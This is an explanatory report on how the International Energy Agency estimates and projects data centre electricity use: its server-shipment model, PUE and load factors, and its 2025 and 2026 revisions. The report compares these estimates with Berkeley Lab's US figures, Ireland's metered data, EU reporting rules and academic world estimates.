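# How the International Energy Agency estimates data centre electricity use, and why other estimates differ

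## What is being estimated, and why it is not simply measured

A data centre is a building, or part of one, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Websites, company databases, video services and artificial intelligence run in data centres. These centres use enough electricity that governments and grid operators now want to know how much. A widely quoted estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation of about thirty mostly wealthy countries that publishes energy statistics and projections.

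In *Energy for AI*, the second chapter of its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of all electricity used. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3%. The 2030 figure comes from the Base Case, the IEA's central projection. The other three projections are Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds. In its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projected about 950 TWh for 2030.

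The figures are widely quoted, sometimes without their date. In October 2026, a European Commission news article, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), still gave 415 TWh as the present annual figure. The IEA says that every figure for past world consumption, including its own, is the output of a model, not a meter reading.

### What a data centre contains

The IEA estimates that servers, the computers that process and store data, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Together these make up the information technology (IT) equipment. Cooling uses most of the rest, and its share ranges from about 7% at an efficient site to over 30% at an inefficient one. Batteries and backup generators are there for power cuts and rarely run,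 and lighting and offices use a little more electricity. The estimate excludes the mobile masts and cables that carry data between the data centre and its users.

Conventional servers rely on central processing units alone, while accelerated servers also have graphics processors or similar chips. Accelerated servers do most AI training and much of the everyday running of AI models. In 2024 they used 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data centre electricity. Analysts often take that 15% as AI's share because they have no better measure. The IEA calls it an imperfect proxy, because some AI runs on conventional servers and some accelerated servers do other scientific computing. The 415 TWh covers all data centre work, including AI.

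The IEA also sorts the sites into three types:

- Enterprise data centres, which a business or institution runs for itself, hold about 28% of capacity, down from 85% in 2005.
- Colocation and service provider data centres, which lease space or computing to customers, hold 36%.
- Hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, hold 37%, up from around 10% in 2010.

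### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and three kinds of capacity

Power is the rate of electricity use, and energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Developers tend to describe a planned data centre by its capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, whereas the IEA's headline figure is in terawatt-hours, so anyone comparing the two has to convert. Mistakes are easy to make because "capacity" has three meanings.

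*Installed IT capacity* is the total rated power of the servers, storage and network devices in place. The IEA estimates it was 68 GW worldwide in 2024. *Total installed capacity* adds the power capacity of cooling and other supporting equipment, which brings the figure to 97 GW. *Maximum designed capacity* is the most power a data centre could support if its owner filled it with equipment.

The IEA contradicts itself on whether designed capacity or total installed capacity is larger. In its second chapter, it writes that designed capacity is "in many instances" smaller. In Annex B, it writes that installed capacity is often smaller, because operators keep some capacity in reserve, leave safety margins or have only partly built out the site. The annex is almost certainly right. In the sentence before the chapter's claim, the IEA notes that many data centres are only partly full, and a partly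 full building should not hold more equipment than it was designed for.

Even in the IEA's own tables, the hyperscale share depends on how capacity is defined. Hyperscale sites have 37% of total installed capacity, the share given above, but 46% of installed IT capacity, because they use relatively little of their power for cooling.

### How hard the equipment runs

The *utilisation rate* is the share of available computing resources in active use over a period. The IEA gives averages below 20% for small, inefficient enterprise sites and up to 50% for well-run hyperscale ones. A server at 20% utilisation uses well over 20% of its rated power, because it draws power even when it is doing no useful work. This *idle power* is around 35% of rated power in modern servers, down from around 60% in 2010.

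The *load factor* reflects both. It is the electricity actually used divided by what the installed capacity would use at full power all year. The world's installed capacity in 2024 was 97 GW, which would have used about 850 TWh at full power all year. The IEA's unrounded estimate of actual use is 416 TWh, so the load factor is 49%. Because idle machines keep drawing power, load factors differ much less between types of site than utilisation rates do.

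*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to overhead such as cooling and lighting. The IEA's typical range runs from around 2 for enterprise sites, where every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another for overhead, to just under 1.15 for hyperscale sites. PUE measures only the overhead, so an operator who switched off a hall of idle servers would save electricity but might well see the site's PUE get worse, because the fixed part of the cooling and lighting would be spread over less computing.

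The IEA's data tables for 2024 put these quantities side by side:

| Type of site | Total installed capacity (GW) | Installed IT capacity (GW) | PUE | Load factor | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 36 | 31 | 1.14 | 53% | 166 |
| Colocation and service provider | 35 | 23 | 1.53 | 48% | 144 |
| Enterprise | 27 | 14 | 1.92 | 45% | 106 |
| World | 97 | 68 | 1.41 | 49% | 416 |

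### What the missing data do to an estimate

An estimate of this kind is essentially the product of three factors, which are the amount of IT equipment, how hard it runs, and the overhead. Errors in these factors multiply, so if an analyst sets each one 20% too high, the estimate comes out 73% too high. This partly explains how the highest published estimate for 2023 can be three times the IEA's. The IEA lists the areas where analysts lack good data, and these gaps do not all bias estimates in the same direction.

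The most basic gap in the data is that very few governments require operators to report their electricity use and then publish comprehensive statistics. Hyperscale and colocation companies mostly do not list data centre electricity separately in their own reports either. Modellers therefore have no measured total to calibrate their estimates against. Adding up company-wide figures is a poor substitute because they may include offices and warehouses, and the electricity used in a rented data hall may be counted by the landlord, the tenant, both or neither.

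Capacity figures are easier to find, but the property firms, consultancies and operators that compile them define capacity differently. Suppose a site is designed for 100 megawatts and its owner has installed only 40. At the world average load factor, the site uses about 0.17 TWh a year, but an analyst who starts from the designed capacity will estimate 0.43 TWh. Such overestimates are largest during a building boom, when many sites are new and still filling.

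Outdated PUE assumptions also tend to push estimates up, because PUE has been falling. The IEA's world average fell from 1.53 in 2020 to 1.41 in 2024. Applying the older value to the 2024 IT load of 295 TWh gives 451 TWh instead of 416 TWh. Applying a hyperscale company's publicised PUE to enterprise sites has the opposite effect, missing about two-fifths of the electricity those sites use.

It is harder to tell whether load factors are too high or too low. They depend on utilisation and idle power, which both vary widely with the workload and the hardware, and data on either are scarce. For 97 GW of capacity, changing the load factor by one percentage point changes the estimate by 8.5 TWh a year, slightly more than all the data centres in Ireland use.

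Data on annual shipments and the installed stock of accelerated servers are limited. Analysts need to know the mix of these servers as well as the number, because one with two accelerator chips has a rated power below 2 kilowatts, while one with eight can exceed 10. Missing 100,000 of the larger kind would leave out about a gigawatt of IT capacity, which is tolerable against today's 68 GW. But the IEA expects the capacity of accelerated servers to grow almost fivefold by 2030, so an error in the starting mix or the growth rate will matter far more by then.

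Commercial data providers sell some of the missing data, including shipments, historical installed IT power and the pipeline of new projects, but the data are often incomplete and the licences usually expensive. Analysts without a subscription therefore use rougher inputs, and outsiders cannot easily check the work of those who have one, though this does not bias estimates in any particular direction. The IEA is also a customer, and its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), a talk to the Environmental Law Institute, cites the market research firm IDC as the source for both equipment stock and operating data. Readers can redo the multiplication behind the table above but cannot reproduce the equipment counts it uses.

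The IEA estimates that China's data centres used about 100 TWh in 2024, a quarter of the world total and 1.1% of China's electricity use, but warns of "substantial data gaps". The IEA presentation, which describes past data as "quite patchy and uncertain", lists among its references a 2021 Chinese government article that cites the grid company State Grid for a share of 2.7%. The two figures probably cover different sets of sites or rest on different assumptions. The difference in date can't explain the gap, because the IEA reports that China's data centres have been growing about twice as fast as its total electricity use, so the later share should be higher. A 50% error in the IEA's estimate for China would change the world total by about 50 TWh, or 12%.

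### Where meters and reporting rules exist

Ireland comes closest to simple measurement. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) adds up the metered electricity that data centres consume. In July 2026 it reported that they used 7,663 gigawatt-hours (7.7 TWh) in 2025, an average draw of about 0.87 GW. This was 10% more than in 2024 and 23% of all metered electricity in the country, up from 5% in 2015.

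Even Ireland's metered figure depends on judgement. The meter data do not mark which customers are data centres, so the CSO identifies them by searching for the names of known operators, consulting industry reports and the internet, and checking what the heaviest electricity users do. This will find a hyperscale campus but probably miss a bank's server room that shares a meter with its offices, which suggests that the Irish figure undercounts small enterprise sites. Ireland also accounts for only about 1.6% of the IEA's estimate of world data centre electricity use in 2025.

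The European Union has the most ambitious reporting law, but the results so far have been disappointing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report to a European database each year. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. According to the EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association, operators must report the capacity of IT equipment only if it was installed after 6 June 2024. The database therefore cannot yet provide a full count of the equipment in place.

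The quality of the reports is also a concern. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, found in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that fears about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting, in 2025. It had already seen significant problems with reliability and reporting formats in the first round.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme that would build public labels on top of the database. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times article *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes the July draft, under which each site above the 500-kilowatt threshold would get two grades from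 A to G, one for water use and one for PUE. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and anything above 1.90 a G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Analysts could then replace some of the stale assumptions described above with public PUE grades for most large data centres in the EU. They would still need other sources for load factors and total consumption, which are not in Linklaters' list of the label's contents. The draft also moves the point at which operators measure IT electricity from the power distribution unit to the rack, so a site's PUE may change from one year to the next even if nothing at the site changes.

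The European Commission is taking comments on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027.

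## How the IEA turns server shipments into electricity use

Few data centres publish meter readings, so the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Its method, described in Annex A of *Energy and AI*, is a bottom-up model, in which analysts count the equipment and multiply by the electricity each unit uses. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the approach over the past two decades.

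Spencer and Singh (2026) explain in the IEA's follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, that the IEA starts from servers because they are the core equipment using electricity in a data centre. Many planned projects will never be built, so adding them up would overestimate electricity use. In Texas, the large sites waiting for a grid connection, mostly data centres, totalled 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW.

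### From shipments to a stock of servers

The main shipment data come from a 2024 IDC series covering 2019 to 2028. The figures after 2024 are forecasts, and those for 2024 probably are in part. The annex gives no source for 2029 and 2030. The IEA checks IDC's numbers against older studies and data from Germany's Borderstep Institute and two technology research firms, Omdia and SemiAnalysis. It does not report how far these sources disagree, or which one it trusts when they do.

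A shipped server may also sit in a warehouse, using no electricity, while it waits for a grid connection. Spencer and Singh report that such connections can take five to ten years in many places. If servers are delivered faster than they can be connected, the model will count some electricity use too early.

To estimate from annual shipments how many servers are in use, the IEA needs to know how long servers last. If shipments grow by 20% a year, a six-year lifetime gives a stock 11% larger than a five-year lifetime does, although the extra servers are the oldest and usually the least powerful. The IEA takes server lifetimes, power consumption, idle power and utilisation rates from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report on the United States and applies them to the whole world. It distinguishes between enterprise, colocation and hyperscale sites, but assumes that an enterprise server in India is as busy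 and lasts as long as one in Ohio.

### What one server uses

The IEA calculates the electricity use of servers with this equation:

average power = (Pmax − Pidle) × u + Pidle

Pmax is the most power a server draws in operation, Pidle is the power it draws when idle, and u is its utilisation rate. The annex labels the result E, as if it were energy, but it is power, measured in watts like Pmax and Pidle. Multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the number of servers gives annual electricity use.

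For example, a conventional server might draw at most 400 watts and idle at 35% of that, or 140 watts. These values are only illustrative. In a hyperscale data centre, at 50% utilisation, the server averages 140 + 0.5 × (400 − 140) = 270 watts. It uses 2,365 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, which a PUE of 1.14 raises to about 2,700 kWh. In an enterprise data centre, at 20% utilisation, the same server averages 192 watts and uses 1,682 kWh a year, but a PUE of 1.92 raises the total to about 3,230 kWh. The enterprise server therefore uses 20% more electricity to do two-fifths of the work, or about three times as much electricity per unit of computing.

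In this equation, raising the enterprise server's utilisation by ten percentage points adds 26 watts, while raising its idle share by ten points adds 32. An error in the idle share affects the estimate more than an equal error in utilisation when utilisation is lower than the idle share, as it is in most enterprise sites. For conventional servers, the IEA takes idle power from a public database of results from SERT, a standard test of server efficiency. For accelerated servers, it relies on estimates in the literature, so it has weaker evidence for the servers whose numbers are growing fastest.

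The annex states that Pmax is distinct from a server's rated power, "especially for accelerated servers", but does not explain why. The likely reason is that manufacturers set the rating so that wiring and power supplies can handle the load if every component draws its maximum power at once, which rarely happens. In an accelerated server, graphics processors account for most of the rated power, and they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other servers.

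If a server rated at 10 kilowatts never draws more than 8, an analyst who puts the rating into the equation will overestimate its electricity use by 25%. Accelerated servers used about 62 TWh in 2024, so the same error across all of them would have added about 16 TWh before overhead. Spencer and Singh expect data centres focused on AI to use around 465 TWh by 2030, when the error could add more than 100 TWh.

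The IEA's own tables give some evidence of such a gap. At 50% utilisation and 35% idle power, the equation gives an average draw of 67.5% of Pmax, but the load factor for hyperscale sites is 53%. The two figures would agree if Pmax were about 79% of rated power. The load factor could also be lower because average utilisation is below 50% or because accelerated servers idle at less than 35% of Pmax.

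### Storage, network equipment and overhead

The data on storage are old. The IEA derives the stock of drives from hard-disk shipment figures that Forbes published in 2021, and takes the split between hard disks and solid-state drives from the Berkeley Lab report. It assumes that drives have the same characteristics in every type of data centre. For network equipment, it estimates the number of devices from the number of ports per server, and assumes that these devices always run at 100% utilisation. It also assumes a uniform mix of ports, except for the very fast equipment that links accelerated servers to each other, which it ties to the number of those servers.

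These shortcuts have little effect on the estimate for now. Storage accounts for about 5% of electricity use, so even a 50% error in the storage figure would change the 2024 total by only about 10 TWh.

PUE matters much more. The IEA sets it by type of site and by climate, using a 2022 study by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet, and assumes that sites of the same type differ between regions only in how much cooling they need. This leaves out other possible causes of regional differences, such as older buildings or half-empty halls. For the change in PUE over time, the annex cites only company data from Google. Google's data centres are hyperscale sites, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a bank or a hospital will improve its server room.

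### Rebuilding the 2024 total

For each type of site, the IEA adds up the electricity use of servers, storage and network equipment and multiplies the sum by the PUE. Anyone can repeat this stage for 2024 with the published figures for hyperscale, colocation and enterprise sites, in that order:

146 × 1.14 + 94 × 1.53 + 55 × 1.92 ≈ 166 + 144 + 106 = 416 TWh

This confirms the arithmetic and not much else, because the uncertain steps lie behind the 146, 94 and 55 TWh of IT electricity.

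The published load factors are not an independent check either. For each type of site, total installed capacity is very close to installed IT capacity multiplied by PUE. For example, colocation sites have 23 GW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.53, which gives the 35 GW in the table. The IEA therefore seems to calculate total capacity from PUE rather than by counting cooling equipment. If so, the load factor is an output of the model, and any errors in utilisation and idle power also affect it.

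Even small errors of this kind can matter. Each percentage point of load factor corresponds to 8.5 TWh, so an error of five points changes the estimate by about 42 TWh, a tenth of the world total. With idle power at 35%, an error of only eight to ten points in average utilisation would produce that difference.

### Dividing the world among regions

The IEA first estimates IT capacity for the whole world, then divides it among regions, mainly using IDC's regional breakdown of the market. For finer detail, it uses data centre revenues and a World Bank index of how digital each economy is. The index dates from 2016, well before the AI boom.

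| Region, 2024 | Installed IT capacity (GW) | PUE | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 1.32 | 183 |
| China | 16 | 1.50 | 102 |
| Europe | 11 | 1.45 | 68 |
| Middle East | 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.5 |
| World | 68 | 1.41 | 416 |

The IEA estimates the world total before dividing it among countries, so a mistake in the division largely cancels out in the total. If the IEA has assigned 10 TWh of IT electricity to the United States that belongs in China, its figure for China is about 15 TWh too low, but its world total is less than 2 TWh too low, because only the difference in PUE between the two countries affects it. The 50 TWh error in the world total considered earlier would arise only if the shipment data missed the Chinese servers altogether. The IEA's figures for single countries are therefore less reliable than its world figure.

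### The projection to 2030

World data centre electricity use grew by 12% a year over five years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In the IEA's Base Case, it grows by almost 15% a year from 2024 to 2030, reaching 946 TWh (unrounded).

The growth comes from computing capacity. Installed IT capacity rises from 68 to 174 GW, a factor of about 2.6, while the load factor falls from 49% to 48%. Capacity rises because there are more servers and each one draws more power. The IEA publishes capacity only in gigawatts, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. However, Spencer and Singh report that annual shipments of accelerator chips grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, and that by 2030 operators add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year.

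By contrast, the fall in the world average PUE from 1.41 to 1.29 makes the 2030 figure nearly 90 TWh lower than it would otherwise be. The average falls because each type of site improves, not because work moves to hyperscale sites, whose share of IT electricity falls slightly. In the IEA's figures, hyperscale sites, which have little left to gain, go from 1.14 to 1.10, while colocation sites go from 1.53 to 1.33 and enterprise sites from 1.92 to 1.71. If colocation and enterprise sites did not improve, the 2030 figure would be about 75 TWh higher. The reliance on Google's data could distort the estimate most at these two types of site.

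The IEA surrounds the Base Case with three others. In its 2025 edition they gave a range for 2030 of 669 to 1,264 TWh:

- In the Lift-Off Case (1,264 TWh), people and companies take up AI faster, and the industry overcomes shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections.
- In the High Efficiency Case (792 TWh), demand for AI and digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but developers use smaller and more efficient models and may run more of the work near the user instead of in large data centres.
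- In the Headwinds Case (669 TWh), adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to make money, and local constraints delay construction.

The entire saving in the IEA's High Efficiency Case comes from the near disappearance of enterprise data centres within six years, which is hard to believe. Their electricity use falls from 106 TWh in 2024 to 10 TWh in 2030, compared with 213 TWh in 2030 in the Base Case. Hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more than in the Base Case. The IEA seems to have reconsidered, because its next edition replaced the 10 TWh figure with 107 TWh.

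### What changed in the 2026 editions

The annex to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, describes the method in almost the same words. Spencer and Singh add newer Omdia data to cross-check shipments, and use project databases from Omdia and BloombergNEF, an energy research company, to help divide capacity among regions. The main IDC series is still the one from 2024. The world and regional tables now use "capacity factor" for the quantity labelled "load factor" in the 2025 edition.

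The IEA has also begun to use satellites to track data centre construction. It reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, and that about a fifth of the US projects with their own gas-fired power had started clearing land or building. The annex does not list satellite data among the model's inputs, so the IEA probably does not use them to calculate its total.

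The historical estimates hardly changed. The one for 2024 is still 416 TWh, and the one for 2023 went from 361 to 360 TWh. The 2025 estimate of 485 TWh is 17% higher than the 2024 one, and includes 224 TWh in the United States and 117 TWh in China. The IEA could not check the 2025 estimate against company reports, because none of the four big hyperscale companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) had published its 2025 consumption when Spencer and Singh were writing. The four used a total of 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. Even that total is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water use.

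| World electricity use (TWh) | 2030, 2025 edition | 2030, 2026 edition | 2035, 2025 edition | 2035, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Case | 946 | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | 1,719 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | 972 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | 707 | 942 |

Spencer and Singh describe the Base Case as updated, but its 2030 figures match those in the 2025 projection almost exactly, including capacity, PUE and electricity use for each type of site. The IEA probably reviewed that projection and kept it, since rerunning the model with new data would be unlikely to produce such close agreement. The regional figures also suggest this, because the Base Case still puts total capacity in the Middle East at 0.7 GW in 2030, although the region's project pipeline is now almost 10 GW.

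There is a reasonable case for leaving the central figure unchanged, despite enormous growth in investment and project pipelines. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is in short supply and could remain so until at least late 2027. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then, roughly the pace of growth in the Base Case. New transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. The IEA repeated this view in June in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), its slides for the Asia Clean Energy Forum.

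The same bottlenecks explain why the Lift-Off projection for 2030 fell by 256 TWh. The treatment of the low cases is harder to follow. Spencer and Singh call Headwinds and High Efficiency "largely unchanged", apart from diverging from the Base Case somewhat later, but the Headwinds projection rose by 164 TWh for 2030 and by 235 TWh for 2035. A later chapter of their report still gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, whose lower end fits the old Headwinds figure rather than the new one of 942 TWh. The gap between Lift-Off and Headwinds in 2030 has shrunk from 595 TWh to 175 TWh. Some narrowing makes sense with a year less to forecast and strong investment under way, but the utilisation rates, idle power and server lifetimes behind all four cases are no better known than in 2025.

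The IEA has published two further reports that cover data centres, *Powering Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its main annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which appeared on 19 November. That day, Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) put the IEA's new figure for 2030 at roughly 1,000 TWh. This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, one of the outlook's projections for the whole energy system, so it is not strictly a new Base Case. It may also have been rounded up, since doubling the 2025 figure of 485 TWh gives 970 TWh. If it is a real revision, the IEA's main projection is now about as high as the Lift-Off Case was in April.

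## Checking the result against Berkeley Lab and academic studies

The closest check on the IEA's figures is for the United States, where Berkeley Lab applies the same method in more detail. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The IEA's estimate for the same year is 154 TWh, one-eighth less.

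### Where the 22 TWh come from

The IEA multiplies 117 TWh of IT electricity by a PUE of 1.31. Shehabi and colleagues attribute 30% of their total to cooling and other infrastructure, which leaves about 123 TWh for IT equipment and implies a PUE of 1.43 (they round it to 1.4). The two IT loads differ by only 5%. At the IEA's PUE, the extra 6 TWh of IT electricity would add about 8 TWh to the total. The other 14 TWh of the difference come from the higher PUE, so most of the difference is in cooling and power supply.

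Neither document explains why the PUEs differ. Both draw on models by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet, who co-authored the Berkeley Lab report. But Shehabi and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of site, compared with the IEA's three, and simulate nine cooling systems using data from 965 US weather stations. Their smallest sites are network closets and server rooms, whose backup power units waste 15% to 23% of the electricity that passes through them. The gap is most likely due to a different mix of sites, but this is an inference, because the IEA does not publish US PUEs by type of site. Shehabi and colleagues also warn that their simulations assume cooling systems work as designed, although they rarely do. This suggests that the IEA's lower PUE for 2023 is less realistic than theirs.

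The estimates may also differ in scope. Shehabi and colleagues include small server rooms, branch offices and telecom sites, whose servers together use roughly 10 TWh. The IEA does not state whether it includes these sites, but it probably counts them as enterprise sites, because it starts from server shipments and describes no step that removes the servers in small rooms. If it did leave them out, that could explain the whole difference in IT load.

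Cryptocurrency mining almost certainly does not explain the gap. Shehabi and colleagues estimate it separately and leave it out of the 176 TWh. The IEA's method annex does not mention mining, but miners use specialised machines that do not appear in server shipment data, so a model built on those data should not count them. The US Energy Information Administration put mining at about 70 TWh in 2023, based on the capacity of known mining sites. If the IEA had included that much, its total would probably be well above Berkeley Lab's.

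### Why the range for 2028 is so wide

For 2028, Shehabi and colleagues give a range of 325 to 580 TWh with no central figure. They expect servers to use between 240 and 380 TWh, storage about 22 TWh and network equipment about 23 TWh, with an average PUE between 1.15 and 1.35. These figures nearly reproduce the range:

(240 + 45) × 1.15 ≈ 328 TWh

(380 + 45) × 1.35 ≈ 574 TWh

With PUE fixed at 1.25, the range would still run from about 355 to 530 TWh. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about servers, especially how many AI servers there will be and how hard they will run.

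Shehabi and colleagues estimate the number of AI servers from two IDC forecasts of graphics processor shipments, a low one from 2023 and a high one from 2024, after demand for AI had jumped. Depending on the forecast, the United States would have about 8 million or 12 million AI servers in 2028, out of almost 37 million servers.

Shehabi and colleagues calculate each AI server's average power much as the IEA does, but treat the server as either working at its operating power or idle. To set the operating power, they measured servers with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and combined the results with public benchmark data. The servers drew on average about three-quarters of their rated power during training, when an AI model is built from data. Because not all work is so demanding, they set operating power at 70% of the rating, and vary it between 60% and 80% for future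 years. They set idle power at 20% of the rating, close to a measured 18%. Servers used for training work 75% to 85% of the time, and those used for inference, or running finished models for users, about 40%.

With these assumptions, an H100 server used for training averages between 5.1 and 7.2 kilowatts. In the high case, each training server uses about 40% more electricity than in the low case (30% for inference), and there are 50% more AI servers. The high case also has the least efficient cooling, while the low case combines the most favourable value for every assumption. The ends of the range are therefore much less likely than the middle.

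Estimates of past electricity use from this kind of model are also uncertain. In 2016 Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014, and expected 73 TWh in 2020. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that consumption was about 60 TWh in 2014 and rose to 76 TWh by 2018. Among other things, the earlier team had assumed that the power of the largest servers would grow by 7% a year, to 20 kilowatts in 2020, whereas the new report uses 10 kilowatts. The earlier team also did not foresee the rise of AI.

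### What Berkeley Lab changed in 2026

The laboratory published its 2025 Update in June 2026. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, used shipment data available up to November 2025 and made several changes to the treatment of AI:

- They added the custom AI chips that companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves, which made up 27% of the AI chips shipped in 2024.
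- They cut the lifetime of accelerated servers from 5.7 years to 5.
- They lowered the utilisation rate for inference from 40% to about 20% in 2030, because industry experts told them that operators size these systems for peak demand and leave them underused the rest of the time.

The last change alone lowers an inference server's average draw from 40% to 30% of its rated power. This change and lower reported chip shipments for 2023 and 2024 reduced the estimates for past years. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, near the bottom of the 185 to 230 TWh that the laboratory had expected. Their growth rate of 14% for that year implies about 168 TWh for 2023, which cuts the gap with the IEA's estimate from 22 to about 14 TWh.

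The update's central projection, the Reference Case, is now far above the IEA's, however. It reaches 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, when data centres would use 11.8% of US electricity. The IEA projects 426 TWh for 2030.

| United States | IT electricity (TWh) | PUE | Total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, IEA | 117 | 1.31 | 154 |
| 2023, Shehabi and colleagues | 123 | 1.43 | 176 |
| 2024, IEA | 139 | 1.32 | 183 |
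| 2024, Smith and colleagues | 132 | 1.45 | 192 |
| 2030, IEA | 345 | 1.23 | 426 |
| 2030, Smith and colleagues | 477 | 1.36 | 649 |

(The Berkeley Lab figures for IT electricity follow from the published totals and overhead.)

The IEA and Berkeley Lab totals for 2024 are only 5% apart, but this is partly a coincidence. The IEA estimates more IT electricity but a lower PUE, and these differences partly cancel out. In 2030 both differences add to the 223 TWh gap, with about 160 TWh coming from IT electricity and about 60 TWh from PUE.

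The PUE part of that gap looks doubtful. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to account for 55% of US data centre electricity in 2030, in facilities with a PUE of 1.136. For the national average PUE to be 1.36, the other equipment would need a PUE of about 2, worse than the IEA's average for enterprise sites today. But most conventional servers are in large sites, where Berkeley Lab's average PUE was already below 1.4 in 2023. If the other equipment had a PUE of 1.5, the total for 2030 would be about 585 TWh and the average PUE would be 1.23, the same as the IEA's.

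That still leaves 160 TWh, which Smith and colleagues attribute to different assumptions about future shipments. The IEA's main series dates from 2024. IDC's newer forecasts cut the number of units expected in 2030 by as much as half but raise expected revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips.

The Berkeley Lab figure is probably too high because Smith and colleagues assign the world's entire supply of custom AI chips to the United States. They do this because IDC has no regional breakdown for these chips, but Google, for one, also runs its chips in Asia and Europe. Raising shipments of custom chips by 15% adds 15 TWh in 2030, so all of them account for roughly 100 TWh. Moving a third of them abroad would therefore lower the US total by only about 33 TWh.

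Smith and colleagues also test their other assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the Reference Case | US total in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 |
| Inference servers busier, and AI servers idle at 30% of rated power | 782 |

The assumptions with the weakest evidence have the largest effect on the result. Some experts told the laboratory that idle power in commercial AI data centres could reach 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. An engineer at a chip manufacturer confirmed the 20% figure, but could not confirm that it applies once customers are running the machines. Combining the extremes gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh, the bottom of which is 95 TWh above the IEA's projection.

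The estimates differ almost entirely in their projections. Smith and colleagues put growth in consumption at 22% in 2025, reaching about 234 TWh, which is close to the IEA's 224 TWh. From 2025 to 2030, the IEA's figures imply growth of 14% a year, while Berkeley Lab's imply 23%. Berkeley Lab expects 29% growth in 2026 alone, so metered or company data for this year should soon show which projection is closer.

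### Academic estimates of the world total

Global estimates have depended far more on the choice of method than on any single assumption. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler multiplied forecasts of data traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic. They estimated 345 to 1,200 TWh for 2020, with a central projection of nearly 3,000 TWh for 2030. Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi took an estimate for 2008, assumed growth of 12% a year and arrived at 990 TWh for 2020.

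Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) instead extended Berkeley Lab's equipment model to the whole world. They found that consumption rose only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, because more efficient servers and the move to large data centres had offset the growth in computing. Traffic is a poor guide to electricity use, since a server can do a lot of work while sending little data. Researchers at the telecom companies Ericsson and Telia later estimated 223 TWh for 2020, using reports from operators that ran about half of the world's data centres. Their estimate supports the equipment model, and Andrae has since cut his central projection for 2030 by two-thirds.

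The estimate from company reports fits the IEA's current model less well. The IEA now estimates that data centres used 269 TWh in 2020, which is a fifth more than the company reports suggest and above the agency's earlier range of 200 to 250 TWh for that year.

The broadest academic check is *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), which reviews more than 100 publications. Kamiya and Coroamă wrote it for 4E, a programme on efficient equipment that operates under the IEA's auspices but is legally separate. They each graded the studies on a six-point scale, based on method, data and how gaps were filled, then settled their differences. The grades are expert opinion, because they tried to devise fixed scoring rules but found that the studies varied too much. They did not grade studies that disclosed too little about their methods, including several by banks and consultancies.

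The studies that Kamiya and Coroamă graded lowest estimated world consumption in 2023 at between 480 and 2,000 TWh. The eight they graded "high" gave 210 to 440 TWh, with an average of 335 TWh. The range is narrower partly because the grade takes the method into account, and they consider extrapolation from traffic a weak method. Five of the nine peer-reviewed world estimates got one of the two lowest grades, so peer review was little help in identifying the stronger estimates.

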